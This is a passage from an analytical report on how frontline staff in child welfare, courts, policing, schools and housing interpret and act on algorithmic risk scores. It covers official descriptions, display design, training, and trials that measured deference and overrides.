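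It isn't clear whether educators read it that way. Perdomo and colleagues know from website records that about two-thirds of schools logged in regularly, and an official told them that counselors mainly used the predictions to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. Neither fact shows what a counselor thought "high risk" meant. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction warned on its website that the score was not the same as the legal category "Children At Risk", and it told schools that a blank score did not mean a student was safe. Officials evidently expected some confusion, but these warnings don't show that anyone misread a score.

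The evaluation of the label's usefulness can't fill this gap. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cutoffs, who were nearly alike except for the label. They estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, with a plausible range from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. A weak effect could mean that educators misunderstood the label, ignored it or had no help to offer. The state's guide recommended starting with the high-risk students but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response, so these explanations are hard to separate.

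Perdomo and colleagues also found that much of the risk was tied to the school and its district. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and among students in the same school, test scores and other individual characteristics were only weakly related to who graduated. A counselor who saw "high risk" beside a student's name might look for a problem in that student's life, even though the label depended a good deal on which school the student attended. The department withdrew the dashboards in October 2023 and told schools to rely on local data.

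### How the five gaps compare

Workers in each of these settings could misread a risk score's target in any of the five ways, but evidence that they have done so is much scarcer.

| Gap | Courts | Chicago police, first list | Wisconsin schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A missed court date or arrest, read as flight or danger. Some judges knew the difference | Being killed, read as shooting someone. Police looked for suspects on the list | Not graduating in four years, read as dropping out. Beliefs not measured |
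| Time window | The period before trial. Many judges gave more weight to the current charge | A future killing. Police used the list to investigate past shootings | Up to seven years ahead. Beliefs not measured |
| Assumed decision | Release, under the practices of the time | Usual policing | The help that earlier students received |
| Scale | A violence flag that meant about a 1 percent chance. Professionals set their own thresholds | "500+", read as near certainty. No direct evidence | "High risk", read as likely to fail. Beliefs not measured |
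| Person or group | Defendants in other places, read as local ones | Associates' deaths, read as a person's own conduct. No direct evidence | A school's record, read as a student's own |

The fourth row has the most direct support in the courts, from the experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues. In Chicago, the first row has the most direct support, although that evidence is about what police did.

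The same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. In the data developers used to build the PSA, 55 percent of people with the highest score for new criminal activity were arrested again before trial. In Cook County, 24 percent of released defendants with that score faced new charges. A judge there who remembered the 55 percent figure from the training materials would have understood what the score predicts but still estimated the risk at more than double the local rate.

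The decision a score assumes can also change after developers finish the tool. The Appeal reports that text message reminders can cut missed court dates by up to 25 percent. If a court starts sending them and keeps its old tool, a defendant given a 40 percent chance of missing court might really have a 30 percent chance. A judge could know exactly which event the score predicts and still have no way to tell that it assumes a court without reminders.

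## Where do mistaken beliefs about scores come from?

Workers learn about a score from official descriptions, the screen that displays it, training, and noticing which cases score high, and any of these can mislead them. Kawakami and colleagues compared what AFST workers believed about the data behind the score with the county's documentation, and saw how workers had formed some of those beliefs. No study has traced a worker's belief about what a score predicts to a particular web page or display. The evidence on wording and design shows how workers could misread what a score predicts, but not how often they have done so.

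### Official wording in Allegheny County

The county and the researchers it hired have described the AFST's forecast in many ways:

| Date | What the score is said to predict or show | A reading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | Future abuse and neglect, future involvement with the agency, or critical incidents | The child is in grave danger |
| August 2018 | Placement if screened in, or another referral if screened out | One of two events, with no way to tell which |
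| April 2019 | Safety problems grave enough for court-ordered placement | The home is unsafe |
| April 2019 | "A standardized summary of available data" | The family has a thick file |
| May 2019 | A later foster care placement | Removal at any time in childhood |
| About 2022 | "Future involvement in child welfare" | Any new contact with the agency |
| April 2024 | Safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal within two years | A judge would find the home unsafe |
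| Current page, undated | "Experiencing harm within two years" | Someone will hurt this child |

These descriptions differ partly because the county dropped the forecast of another referral in late 2018. The other differences are mostly in the wording.

The 2017 entry comes from a report by the tool's developers, published by Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They wrote that the model would help screeners find the children at greatest risk of all three outcomes. In the same report, they explained that they could not predict harm itself because they would have needed records of children whom the agency left alone after a report, and no such records exist. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were too rare to model. The developers chose to predict placement and another referral instead, but a reader who stopped at the list of aims would think the score predicted abuse.

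In August 2018, the department named both events, the two-year window and the decision that each forecast assumed. By May 2019, its web page mentioned only a later foster care placement, without the window or the assumed decision.

Two documents from April 2019 describe the score differently. Vaithianathan and colleagues tied it to danger in the home, describing safety problems so significant that they lead to a court-ordered placement. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) called the score a summary of data, which describes what goes into it but not what event it predicts. A screener who took that description literally would sound like the Douglas County caseworker who said a high score meant "a lot of risk factors".

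On an older version of the county's web page, whose latest item dates from May 2022, the department wrote that the score predicts future involvement in child welfare. In the next sentence it mentioned removal from home as if it were the same thing. New referrals were about five times as common as placements in the county's 2010 to 2014 records, so a reader who counted a new referral as "involvement" would have a much more common event in mind.

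The department's current page uses the word "harm" where its 2024 report referred to a judge's removal order. This is the clearest example of wording that could lead readers to mistake what the score predicts. The developers had already ruled out a forecast of harm in 2017. But these pages are for the public, and screeners may never have read them.

### What the screen adds

The score's name and on-screen display may suggest to screeners that it measures current danger. The developers called the first version the Family Risk Score, and staff already associated the word "risk" with imminent danger. The screen showed the score as a thermometer, which normally measures current temperature. In a survey reported by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 44 percent of screeners found the thermometer at least somewhat helpful and 19 percent found it of little or no help. The survey had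 no question about what screeners thought it measured.

Beside the score, screeners saw a category. The developers calculated what had happened to past referrals in each one:

| Category | Placement within two years | Another referral within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8% | 30% |
| Medium | 4.4% | 42% |
| High | 8.9% | 55% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 22.3% | 47% |
| All referrals | 9.7% | 44% |

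Children in the "high" category were slightly less likely than average to enter care. The county had put the referrals with the highest placement scores in the mandatory category, and a referral could count as "high" on either forecast. So for most of the scale, the category was a better guide to whether someone would report the family again than to whether the child would enter care. A screener who knew that the tool forecast placement could reasonably, but wrongly, have taken "high" to mean a high risk of placement.

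In late 2018, a bar running from green at 1 to red at 20 replaced the thermometer display. Drivers learn to read green as go and red as stop, and the staff's "yellow reports" fall in between. The color also changes evenly along the bar because each score covers an equal share of the records, but the chance of placement rises much faster near the top.

The rule for high scores may also mislead screeners. County leaders chose the first cutoff for a mandatory screen-in by looking at children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. Of 123 such children in the records, 60 scored above it. Some had been injured before the referral or at the time of it, so the developers used these cases as examples of high-risk families, not to test whether the score could predict a death. A screener who heard how the county set the cutoff could easily conclude that the score predicts deaths.

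Official documents are also inconsistent about how binding the rule is. According to the older web page, the agency "must" investigate a referral above the threshold, but according to a footnote in the 2019 evaluation summary, the flag only sets a default. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that screeners would see the high-risk label and ask, "do I have to assign this?" A worker can answer that question about duty without thinking about what the score predicts.

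The high-risk and low-risk labels introduced in 2018 make it even easier to overlook the forecast. A low-risk referral carries the words "recommended screen out", and neither label includes a probability in the wording given by Vaithianathan and colleagues. In their test records, a child entered care within two years in about 48 percent of referrals that qualified for the high-risk label and about 8 percent of those that qualified for the low-risk label.

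### Why agencies told workers so little

Allegheny County published a great deal about the AFST but deliberately told its own screeners little. The methodology report for the second version lists all 126 facts that carry a weight, and the weights are available on request. The workers Kawakami and colleagues met mainly remembered being shown how to run the tool and view the score. Few could recall anyone telling them authoritatively which facts it used.

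Before the launch, the county gave all its screening staff a three-hour training session on how the developers built the model and how well it predicted. But five of the nine screeners in the study had used the AFST since they started the job, so they probably joined too late to attend.

The people who designed and ran the tool worried that screeners who knew too much would manipulate it. The worry was reasonable, because screeners enter the names and the types of allegation that the model uses. A screener could add a father with a jail record to try to get an investigation, or leave him out to try to close the referral. One worker in the study, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, spoke of not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if doing so would raise the score unfairly. This is the kind of adjustment the designers feared, and secrecy had not prevented it,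 since the worker had formed the belief anyway.

Publishing the list of facts and weights could also replace one set of mistaken beliefs with another. The developers warned in their 2017 report that even researchers could not interpret the list, because the model may leave out a strong predictor that overlaps with others. Suppose a mother's time in jail and her earlier referrals usually go together. The model might give nearly all the weight to the referrals, and a screener who saw the list would wrongly conclude that jail has little to do with placement.

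Both arguments concern the inputs and give no reason to be vague about the prediction target. Knowing that the score forecasts court-ordered removal within two years would not help a screener raise or lower it. There is also no sign that the county meant to hide the target, and some workers could state it correctly.

Housing workers described similar secrecy. One county worker told Kuo and colleagues that the HAA's developers had instructed a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". This account is secondhand, but it fits the county's secrecy about the calculation. The county had nonetheless published detailed technical reports. After the researchers used comic strips to explain that material to the same worker, the worker expected to be "more upfront" with applicants about their scores.

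Preventing staff from manipulating scores is a weaker reason for secrecy here, because the software collects the applicant's records itself. But applicants could still try to influence their scores. One participant with experience of homelessness left the study planning to send the county updated medical documents to improve her chances. That is legitimate, but an applicant who knew that emergency room visits counted could also go more often.

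### Learning by guessing and rerunning

AFST screeners taught themselves to predict the tool's scores. They would research a family's history and guess the score before running the tool. They sat close together in an open office and talked over scores that surprised them, although the official procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to a referral. Some also ran the same referral with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records affected the score. With practice, many of their guesses were accurate.

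Workers learn from these methods what changes the score. A screener who bets on a score compares her guess with the actual score. One who reruns a case without the father compares the scores with and without his records. Neither comparison includes what later happens to the child. To learn from experience what a score of 19 predicts, a screener would have to follow many children with that score for two years.

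A tool that forecasts placement and one that forecasts another referral could both give higher scores to families with many earlier reports. A screener could then become very good at guessing either tool's scores without knowing which tool she had been given. The first version of the AFST contained two such models and showed only the higher score.

That design could make a rerun misleading even about how much the inputs matter. Suppose a referral with one child has a placement score of 16 and a re-referral score of 14, so the screen shows 16. When the screener leaves out the father, the placement score falls to 11, the re-referral score stays at 14, and the screen shows 14. She sees a drop of two points and concludes that he hardly matters. But leaving him out lowered the placement score by five points, and the screen now shows the score for re-referral instead of placement.

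The current tool has only the placement model, but a rerun can still mislead. The screen shows the score of the highest-scoring child, so leaving someone out of the rerun may change which child's score appears. A fall from 20 to 18 may not show, because both scores can produce the same high-risk label. Removing a relative also removes all of that person's records, so the screener cannot tell whether the jail record or the child welfare history changed the score.

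Scores can also change when nobody has edited the referral. The second version counts earlier referrals within fixed periods, such as the past 90 days, so a referral can drop out of the count overnight. The department has acknowledged that the first version initially took some facts from finished data tables, although at the time of a call that information was still in temporary tables. Either could produce a jump that looks random. Kawakami and colleagues do not establish what caused the fall from 14 to 7 that damaged one supervisor's trust.

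Screeners can also expect the wrong score because they remember reports that the model can no longer use. Under state rules, an unfounded report disappears from the system one year and 120 days after the agency receives it or closes services. A screener who remembers three such reports from years ago may expect a much higher score than the model calculates from the remaining records.

Workers could send questions and comments through the tool, but they told the researchers that they rarely received a useful answer. They mostly wanted to know about inputs: which databases the tool searched, which relatives had raised the score, and whether a dead relative could still affect it. Answers would have improved their guesses about the scores, but workers might still not have learned what the scores predict.

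### Beliefs about inputs compared with the model

Kawakami and colleagues checked several common beliefs against the model as the county had documented it:

| What workers believed | What the documentation showed |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Welfare records raise the score | The county dropped public benefit records in late 2018 |
| More people on the referral, including children, raise the score | Parents, alleged perpetrators and victims had positive weights, but the number of children had a negative one |
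| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had used it since 2018 |

Of the screeners' beliefs, the one about earlier referrals is the easiest to learn from experience, because they see the history and the score together many times a week. Still, they knew it was only a tendency, and one said that a long history "doesn't necessarily mean that you're going to get a big score".

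The belief about benefits was out of date, and it had never been reliable. The department reported that, under the first version, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families that did not receive them. Workers were partly right that poverty still mattered, because the second version's list includes the poverty rate of the family's area and whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth.

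Workers who believed that more children meant a higher score may often have been right about the score they saw on the screen, despite the negative weight. That weight applies to each child's own score, while the screen shows the highest score on the referral. If every child had an independent 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, 15 percent of referrals with one child would reach that level, compared with 39 percent of referrals with three children. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real difference would be smaller, but it could still outweigh a small negative weight.

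Staff who thought the model ignored the allegation were right about its first version. The county redesigned the display in 2018 to remind staff that the model was new, but some never learned what had changed. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then added new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a case with an old truancy allegation and reran it, and the score went up. The rerun corrected the screener's mistaken belief, but that belief was only about an input to the score.

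Workers noticed some patterns that they could not explain from the scores alone. Several had noticed that the AFST tended to give higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial groups, and some wondered whether it used race directly. They could not tell whether race itself or something correlated with it was responsible. The AFST does not use race directly, but the difference they noticed was real. Through the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children had scores from 15 to 20.

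The comparison is also limited because it is unclear which version of the model some of the weights come from. Kawakami and colleagues mention weights for substance abuse and neurotic disorders, but the second version's published list contains no separate diagnoses. At least some of their weights must therefore come from another version, and the county was using the third by the time of their visits. The county's own documents clearly show when it dropped benefits and added allegations as predictors, but the sign of the weight on the number of children is less certain for the tool these workers were using.

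A worker can be wrong about an input and right about the target. For example, a screener might think the tool ignores allegations but know that it predicts removal. Correct knowledge of an input can even encourage a worker to misread the target. One of the allegation categories added in 2018 is "Imminent Risks". A screener who selects it and sees the score rise has correctly learned that the model uses this category, but could naturally conclude that the score measures imminent risk.

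## How do workers' beliefs affect whether they follow the score?

A worker who misreads a score can investigate too few families or too many. Suppose that in a hypothetical county, a certain score means a 10 percent chance of placement in care, and a screener opens an investigation whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above 15 percent. If she reads the score as the chance of harm, she screens the referral out. But if a third of harmed children in the county are placed in care, and no other children are, a 10 percent chance of placement implies a 30 percent chance of harm. She would have screened the referral in if she had understood the score.

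The error runs the other way in a second invented county. There, 90 percent of harmed children enter care, and so do 10 percent of the others, perhaps because a parent has died or gone to prison. A score that means a 20 percent chance of placement clears the screener's threshold if she reads it as harm. But the chance of harm, h, has to satisfy

0.20 = 0.90h + 0.10(1 − h),

which gives h = 12.5 percent. A screener who understood the score would close the referral.

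Let a be the chance of placement for a harmed child, b the chance for any other child, and p the chance of placement that the score represents. Then the chance of harm is h = (p − b) / (a − b). Confusing p with h changes a decision only when the screener's threshold lies between the two. In the first county, a family with a 20 percent chance of placement has a 60 percent chance of harm, so the screener would send an investigator whether or not she understood the score. Misreading could therefore be common and still change few decisions. Correcting it would raise the number of investigations in the first county and lower it in the second.

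Researchers have measured how often real decisions agree with scores, what staff do when a score is wrong, and what happens when a county withholds scores at random. None of these studies gave different workers different descriptions of what the score predicts. Researchers can therefore only infer the effect of beliefs from workers' behavior, which usually has several explanations.

### How much agreement is deference?

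Allegheny's supervisors followed the high-risk protocol in about 61 percent of the referrals it covered. That figure overstates how often they deferred to the score, because they would have investigated many of those families without it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) estimated how many by calculating the scores the AFST would have given to referrals made before its launch. The study covered 11,802 referrals made between January 2015 and December 2017 in which staff could choose whether to investigate.

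Before the launch, staff screened in 58 percent of the referrals that would have met the threshold for a mandatory screen-in, and afterward they screened in 71 percent. The share of all referrals that staff investigated stayed at about 45 percent, because they investigated fewer families with low and moderate scores. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed in August 2016 could explain the increase, although the researchers saw no sign of new policies or a different mix of calls.

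Rittenhouse and colleagues made a similar comparison with 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the AFST, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than referrals involving white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch, and by 6.0 points among referrals that scored 18 to 20. In the yearly figures, the overall gap appears to have widened again later, but the reduction among the highest-scoring referrals appears to have lasted.

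The high-risk protocol applies to most referrals with those scores, so the protocol may have changed decisions more than the scores themselves did. A supervisor who wants to screen out one of these referrals has to justify the decision, whatever she thinks the score predicts. The pattern doesn't prove this, because a screener might also find a score of 19 more persuasive than a 15. But a county could see much of this effect even if its staff didn't know what the score meant.

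In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues instead compared the staff's actual decisions with those the AFST would have made alone, and found that the workers had reduced the racial disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical", because Allegheny never meant the tool to decide without people. Both findings can be true, because staff who use the tool may treat Black and white families more evenly than either the staff or the tool would alone.

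Neither comparison shows why staff set a particular score aside, or whether the workers who narrowed the gap knew that the score predicts removal.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

The software fault in the AFST's early years let researchers see whether staff simply followed the score. The fault often replaced counts of past events with zeros, so most of the wrong scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been.

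Among referrals that displayed a score from 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. They also resisted some false alarms, screening in 57 percent of referrals that displayed the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all referrals that displayed it. The later investigations suggest that these were mostly sensible choices. Among investigated referrals that displayed a score from 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for services more than half the time when the score was understated, and 15 percent of the time otherwise.

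These results rule out blind obedience to the score, but they don't show that any screener noticed a mistake. Screeners could still see the correct records in the county's database. If a screener read about a family's three earlier referrals and decided to investigate, her decision would match the correct score better than the displayed one, even if she never looked at the score and didn't know what it predicted.

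One finding suggests that staff were not simply deferring to the score. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the investigation rate for these referrals had risen by 13 percentage points since the tool's launch. If the displayed score made so little difference, something else about the tool's introduction must have contributed to the rise. Perhaps it prompted staff to read family histories more carefully, which would have helped even when the score was wrong.

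De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against using how often workers follow the score to measure how much they trust it, because what the caller said or a recent investigation may matter more to the decision than an accurate forecast.

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the AFST launched and at least 300 after, with screeners who started after the launch. For similar referrals with the same score, senior screeners were far more likely to screen in. The newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. They found no evidence that either group was better at compensating for wrong scores.

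The study used administrative records, which contain nothing about what screeners believed, so it cannot show whether beliefs explain how newer staff used the score. Newer staff may have trusted the score more or understood it less, since many of them had missed the training at the launch. But their behavior could also be explained by their never having screened calls without a score, or by a new employee's greater reason to avoid an argument with a supervisor.

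### Why Douglas County's teams kept their decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between a referral's score and the team's decision in the recorded Douglas County meetings. They estimated by regression that each additional point changed the log-odds of an investigation by −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), a negligible 2 percent fall in the odds.

The estimate is too imprecise to show that scores had no influence. Its margin of error for the effect of a ten-point rise in the score ranges from a cut of about 60 percent in the odds of an investigation to an increase of about 80 percent. The teams' discussions after they opened the score are better evidence, and the researchers found only two in which a high score changed the decision.

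In the first case, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After a score of 16 appeared, a caseworker pointed out that the child had lacerations and that nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its mind. In the second case, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable." The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

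The DCDA doesn't use the current report, so neither score contained information about the lacerations or the alleged sexual abuse. The first team may have misread the 16 as evidence that someone had cut the child, or they may have reasoned, sensibly, that a family with a worrying history deserved less benefit of the doubt, but their decision would have been the same either way.

Far more often, teams explained away high scores they disagreed with. When one family scored 19, a team said the family's earlier problems "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. Another team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent, but the child was spending nights with a different parent and a new stepparent. Teams defended four decisions to screen out by saying the family was already in contact with a social worker or that someone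 had already referred the parents to a substance abuse counselor.

Some of these reasons are good. If a caseworker is already visiting a family, a new investigation may add little even if the forecast is correct. The argument about the past is weaker, because old problems can be good predictors of whether a child will enter care. A team could make any of these arguments while knowing that the score predicts placement, so better knowledge of what it predicts might not have changed many decisions.

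Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite, you're good." The teams also ignored scores in the middle of the scale.

The county's procedure probably contributed too. Teams opened the score after spending about ten minutes on the average referral, and changing their decision then meant reopening an agreement among several colleagues. One team member said of the score, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

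Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also worked on the study of the recordings, published the results of the county's randomized trial in 2025. According to the summary in the recordings study, teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals, and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers were especially afraid of missing a child in danger. That fear could make a worker act on a high score whatever she believed it predicted.

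*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that the trial also found slightly shorter discussions but couldn't detect effects on what later happened to the children. The pandemic had disrupted the trial, and because the county had randomized teams by day, a family could have a team with the score for one report and a team without it for the next.

### Using a score without following it

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. They randomized by household, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The tool scored the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20, and a score of 20 meant a 48 percent risk. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of decisions where it was available.

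Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). Both results are close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so the true effects could be much smaller. But this is still some of the strongest evidence that a score can help children.

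Yet the teams did not obviously defer to the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not the score was available, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. An auditor who checked only whether decisions agreed with scores would have concluded that staff were ignoring the tool.

The teams seem to have changed which children they investigated within each range of scores. Among children whose referrals the teams screened out, those in the group with scores later came to slightly less harm than those in the group without. Among children the teams did investigate, investigators found an injury on about 11 percent in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the group without. In their notes, teams with scores also more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new.

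Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on how the new allegation fitted into it. The benefits came mostly in complicated referrals, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. This account would also fit Allegheny, where investigations of high-risk families rose even when the screen showed a score that was far too low.

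According to Grimon and Mills, these workers knew what the tool predicted. In conversations at the end of the trial, supervisors recalled that it "only summarized history" and didn't cover every dimension of "future maltreatment risk". A worker who thinks of the score that way has good reason to look elsewhere for signs of current danger. But these conversations didn't test workers' understanding, and "summarized history" describes what goes into the score without mentioning removal. The trial also had no comparison group with mistaken beliefs. The researchers can't rule out that any prompt to think about a family's history would have worked as well.

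Supervisors in Northampton County made decisions more in line with a risk score when they had access to it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months, randomizing whether supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. The supervisors were deciding which investigations needed closer attention, not whether to open one. When they had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and receive services, and there were fewer later referrals for maltreatment. Decisions about lower-risk children barely changed.

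The fall in later referrals suggests that some of the extra attention helped. But if the score forecasts placement, as Allegheny's does, a supervisor who sees it at this stage might misread it as a measure of present danger and remove a child because of it. The removal would make the forecast come true, so her misreading would appear in the records as a correct prediction. Allegheny County reduces this risk by keeping the AFST score from investigators.

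### When the label matters more than the forecast

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States whose tool forecasts removal within 24 months and displays the result as a score, a category and a color from green to red. The county never told staff what to do about each category. The researchers compared referrals whose predicted risk fell just below a boundary between categories with those just above it.

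Labeling a family's risk "very high" in red instead of "high" in orange made teams more likely to screen the family in and to choose a formal investigation, even though families on either side of the boundary had almost the same chance of removal. The score predicts the same event for both colors, so beliefs about which event it predicts can't explain the difference. Workers may instead have treated red as an instruction.

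However, this happened at only one of the four boundaries. Two others made no clear difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" made an investigation less likely, which is hard to explain. With several boundaries and outcomes tested, one or two striking results could be due to chance.

The study's broader results are even weaker. The county could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and the draft reports modest effects on low-risk referrals, with the effects fading over time. According to the abstract, the researchers found this by comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool's launch. But according to the limitations section, they could not make that comparison because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones throughout the period. Morning teams also screened in 48 percent of referrals and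 afternoon teams 37 percent, and some of that difference may be unrelated to the tool.

### Complying without believing

Workers can follow a score they don't believe. Some of the Allegheny workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed said they complied because the county monitored overrides. A worker in that position might know what the score predicts and think it irrelevant, or have no opinion about it.

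Workers may also be wrong about how much they defer to the score. One worker in that study denied that the score had any influence, but the researchers saw the same worker change a recommendation after running the tool. This is only one person, and the change may have had another cause, but it is a good reason not to rely on interviews alone to find out how much a score matters.

Douglas County had no default decision for high scores, but its workers could still feel pressure. In one recorded meeting, a team that had decided to screen out a case worried that a supervisor might overturn the decision "because of the score". A team in that situation might understand the score and still investigate a family because it expected its supervisor to misread the score.

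In Allegheny, supervisors must justify each override of the high-risk default in writing, which makes it easier to agree with the default than to disagree. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that its intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day. Even a few extra minutes per override could add up, and a tired supervisor might let a borderline referral go to investigation.

The way the county measures success may add to the pressure to follow the score. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) treated an increase in the share of "higher risk" children whom staff screened in as one sign of improvement. By that standard, every override of a high score counts against the result, including one that a supervisor had good reason to make. The goal is still reasonable for a county that thinks it has been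 missing children at serious long-term risk.

The pressure to follow the score has limits, since staff screened out about a third of the referrals that displayed the mandatory label. But because of this pressure, the overall rate of agreement is a poor guide to what workers believe. If monitoring keeps a supervisor who doubts the score from overriding it, explaining more clearly what it predicts will not change what she does.

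### Right about safety, wrong about placement

To judge whether an override was a mistake, researchers usually check what happened to the child. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a referral as a false negative if staff screened it out and any child on it entered foster care within six months. They take such a removal to mean that staff left a child in circumstances that led to severe maltreatment. After the AFST's launch, false negatives fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving white children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of referrals involving Black children.

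That is probably true of many removals in the first few weeks. But a later removal may follow a new event, such as a mother's relapse in July after a supervisor closed the referral in March. In that case, the score correctly predicted placement, but the supervisor may still have been right that the children were safe in March.

Invented numbers show how far apart these two standards can be. Suppose supervisors close 100 high-scoring referrals, each about one child:

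| | An investigator would have found danger | There was no danger to find |
|---|---|---|
| The child enters care within two years | 6 | 24 |
| The child stays out of care | 3 | 67 |

The supervisors made 30 mistakes if judged by placement, but nine if judged by whether the children were safe at the time. Only six cases appear in both counts. In 24 cases, the override was wrong about placement but right about safety. In three others, the child was in danger but never entered care, perhaps because nobody called again. A study that relied on placement records would count those three overrides as correct.

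The law can also require workers to override an accurate score. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, trainers told staff before the trial that a child with a long history would probably score high, but that the agency should not investigate unless the new allegation met the state's definition of abuse or neglect. A worker who closes such a referral may still believe the forecast.

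Even when an investigation is lawful, it may not help the family with the highest score. Grimon and Mills found that the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before their referral. Suppose another visit would cut one such child's chance of harm from 50 to 48 percent, while a first visit to a lower-scoring child would cut that child's chance from 20 to 8 percent. A team that can make only one visit should go against the scores and choose the second child, because that visit would reduce the chance of harm by six times as much.

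Allegheny's managers reasonably want staff to look beyond the immediate allegation, because an early investigation might bring a family help that keeps the children at home. Some of the 24 children in the table might never have entered care if a caseworker had visited in time. For those children, the override would have been a mistake even though they were safe at the time. It is still unclear whether investigations prevent many such removals. Grimon and Mills found no significant effect of the score on removals, but their trial was too small to detect even a large effect.

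## Have training or interface changes corrected the misreading?

Nobody has yet shown that training or interface changes have corrected the misreading. Counties have trained their staff, and researchers have tried practice cases, comic strips, explanatory screens and different ways of displaying risk. But nobody has published a comparison of what working staff thought a score predicted before and after one of these changes. Some of the changes affected how people used a score or how much they trusted it, but a worker can trust a score more and still be wrong about what it means.

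Most of the new displays also explain a score's inputs but include little about the outcome it predicts. A screener can learn that a mother's earlier referrals raised a score to 19 and still believe that 19 means someone is hurting the child.

| Remedy | Who took part | What it explained | What researchers learned about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFST training | Working staff | How to run the tool and, at the launch, how the developers built it | How well staff thought they understood the score, asked once, afterward |
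| DCDA training | Working staff | Which records the score used and left out | What staff said in later meetings |
| Practice with AI-assisted screening | Novices | Nothing directly, since participants learned by doing | When they disagreed with the AI, and why |
| Comic strips about HAA | 21 people, including four county workers who ran it | The whole design, including the target | What participants said they had learned |
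| Sibyl, a set of explanatory screens | 13 working screeners, and 12 data or social scientists | Mostly inputs | Trust, confidence and which screens seemed helpful |
| Ideas for new AFST displays | 12 working screeners and supervisors | Mostly inputs | Opinions of the ideas |

### What two counties taught their staff

Before launching the AFST, Allegheny County held a three-hour session on how the developers built the tool and how well it predicted. About five years later, three supervisors and three screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that their training years before had taught them how to run the tool and view the score. At least two of those supervisors had used the AFST since its launch, so they had probably attended the three-hour session and forgotten most of the explanation.

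In the early 2017 survey, nearly all screeners said they understood what the score predicts. Their answers can't show what effect the training had, because nobody had asked them before the training. A persuasive trainer can also make people more confident without making their beliefs more accurate.

Douglas County required everyone on its review teams to take a three-hour course on the DCDA. According to Eiermann and colleagues, trainers told staff that the score was based on past child welfare referrals and public benefits records, not on the current report, and that it did not require any particular decision. They did not teach the technical details. The researchers don't mention the prediction target in their summary of the course, although the trainers may well have covered it.

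Some staff learned at least one of these lessons. The caseworker who said that an injured child's score "would be a 1" without the family's history knew that the tool ignored the current report. The lesson about records was less successful. One caseworker expected a high score because of a parent's criminal history, and another thought a score was probably low because the only thing on record was a single drunk-driving charge. The DCDA used no criminal justice records about parents. The teams looked at those records before opening the score, so they could easily have assumed that the tool used them too.

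Those mistakes are about inputs. Some staff said they didn't understand what the score meant, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. The course evidently left gaps, though staff might have known even less without it. The recordings can't show whether it helped, because every caseworker had taken it and nobody had asked staff beforehand what they thought the score meant.

Every member of a team may not need to understand the score, because the teams made their decisions together and one person in the room could usually explain it. But that person has to speak up when a colleague calls a score of 12 "neutral" or looks for signs of malnutrition to justify a 19.

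### Practice in disagreeing with a score

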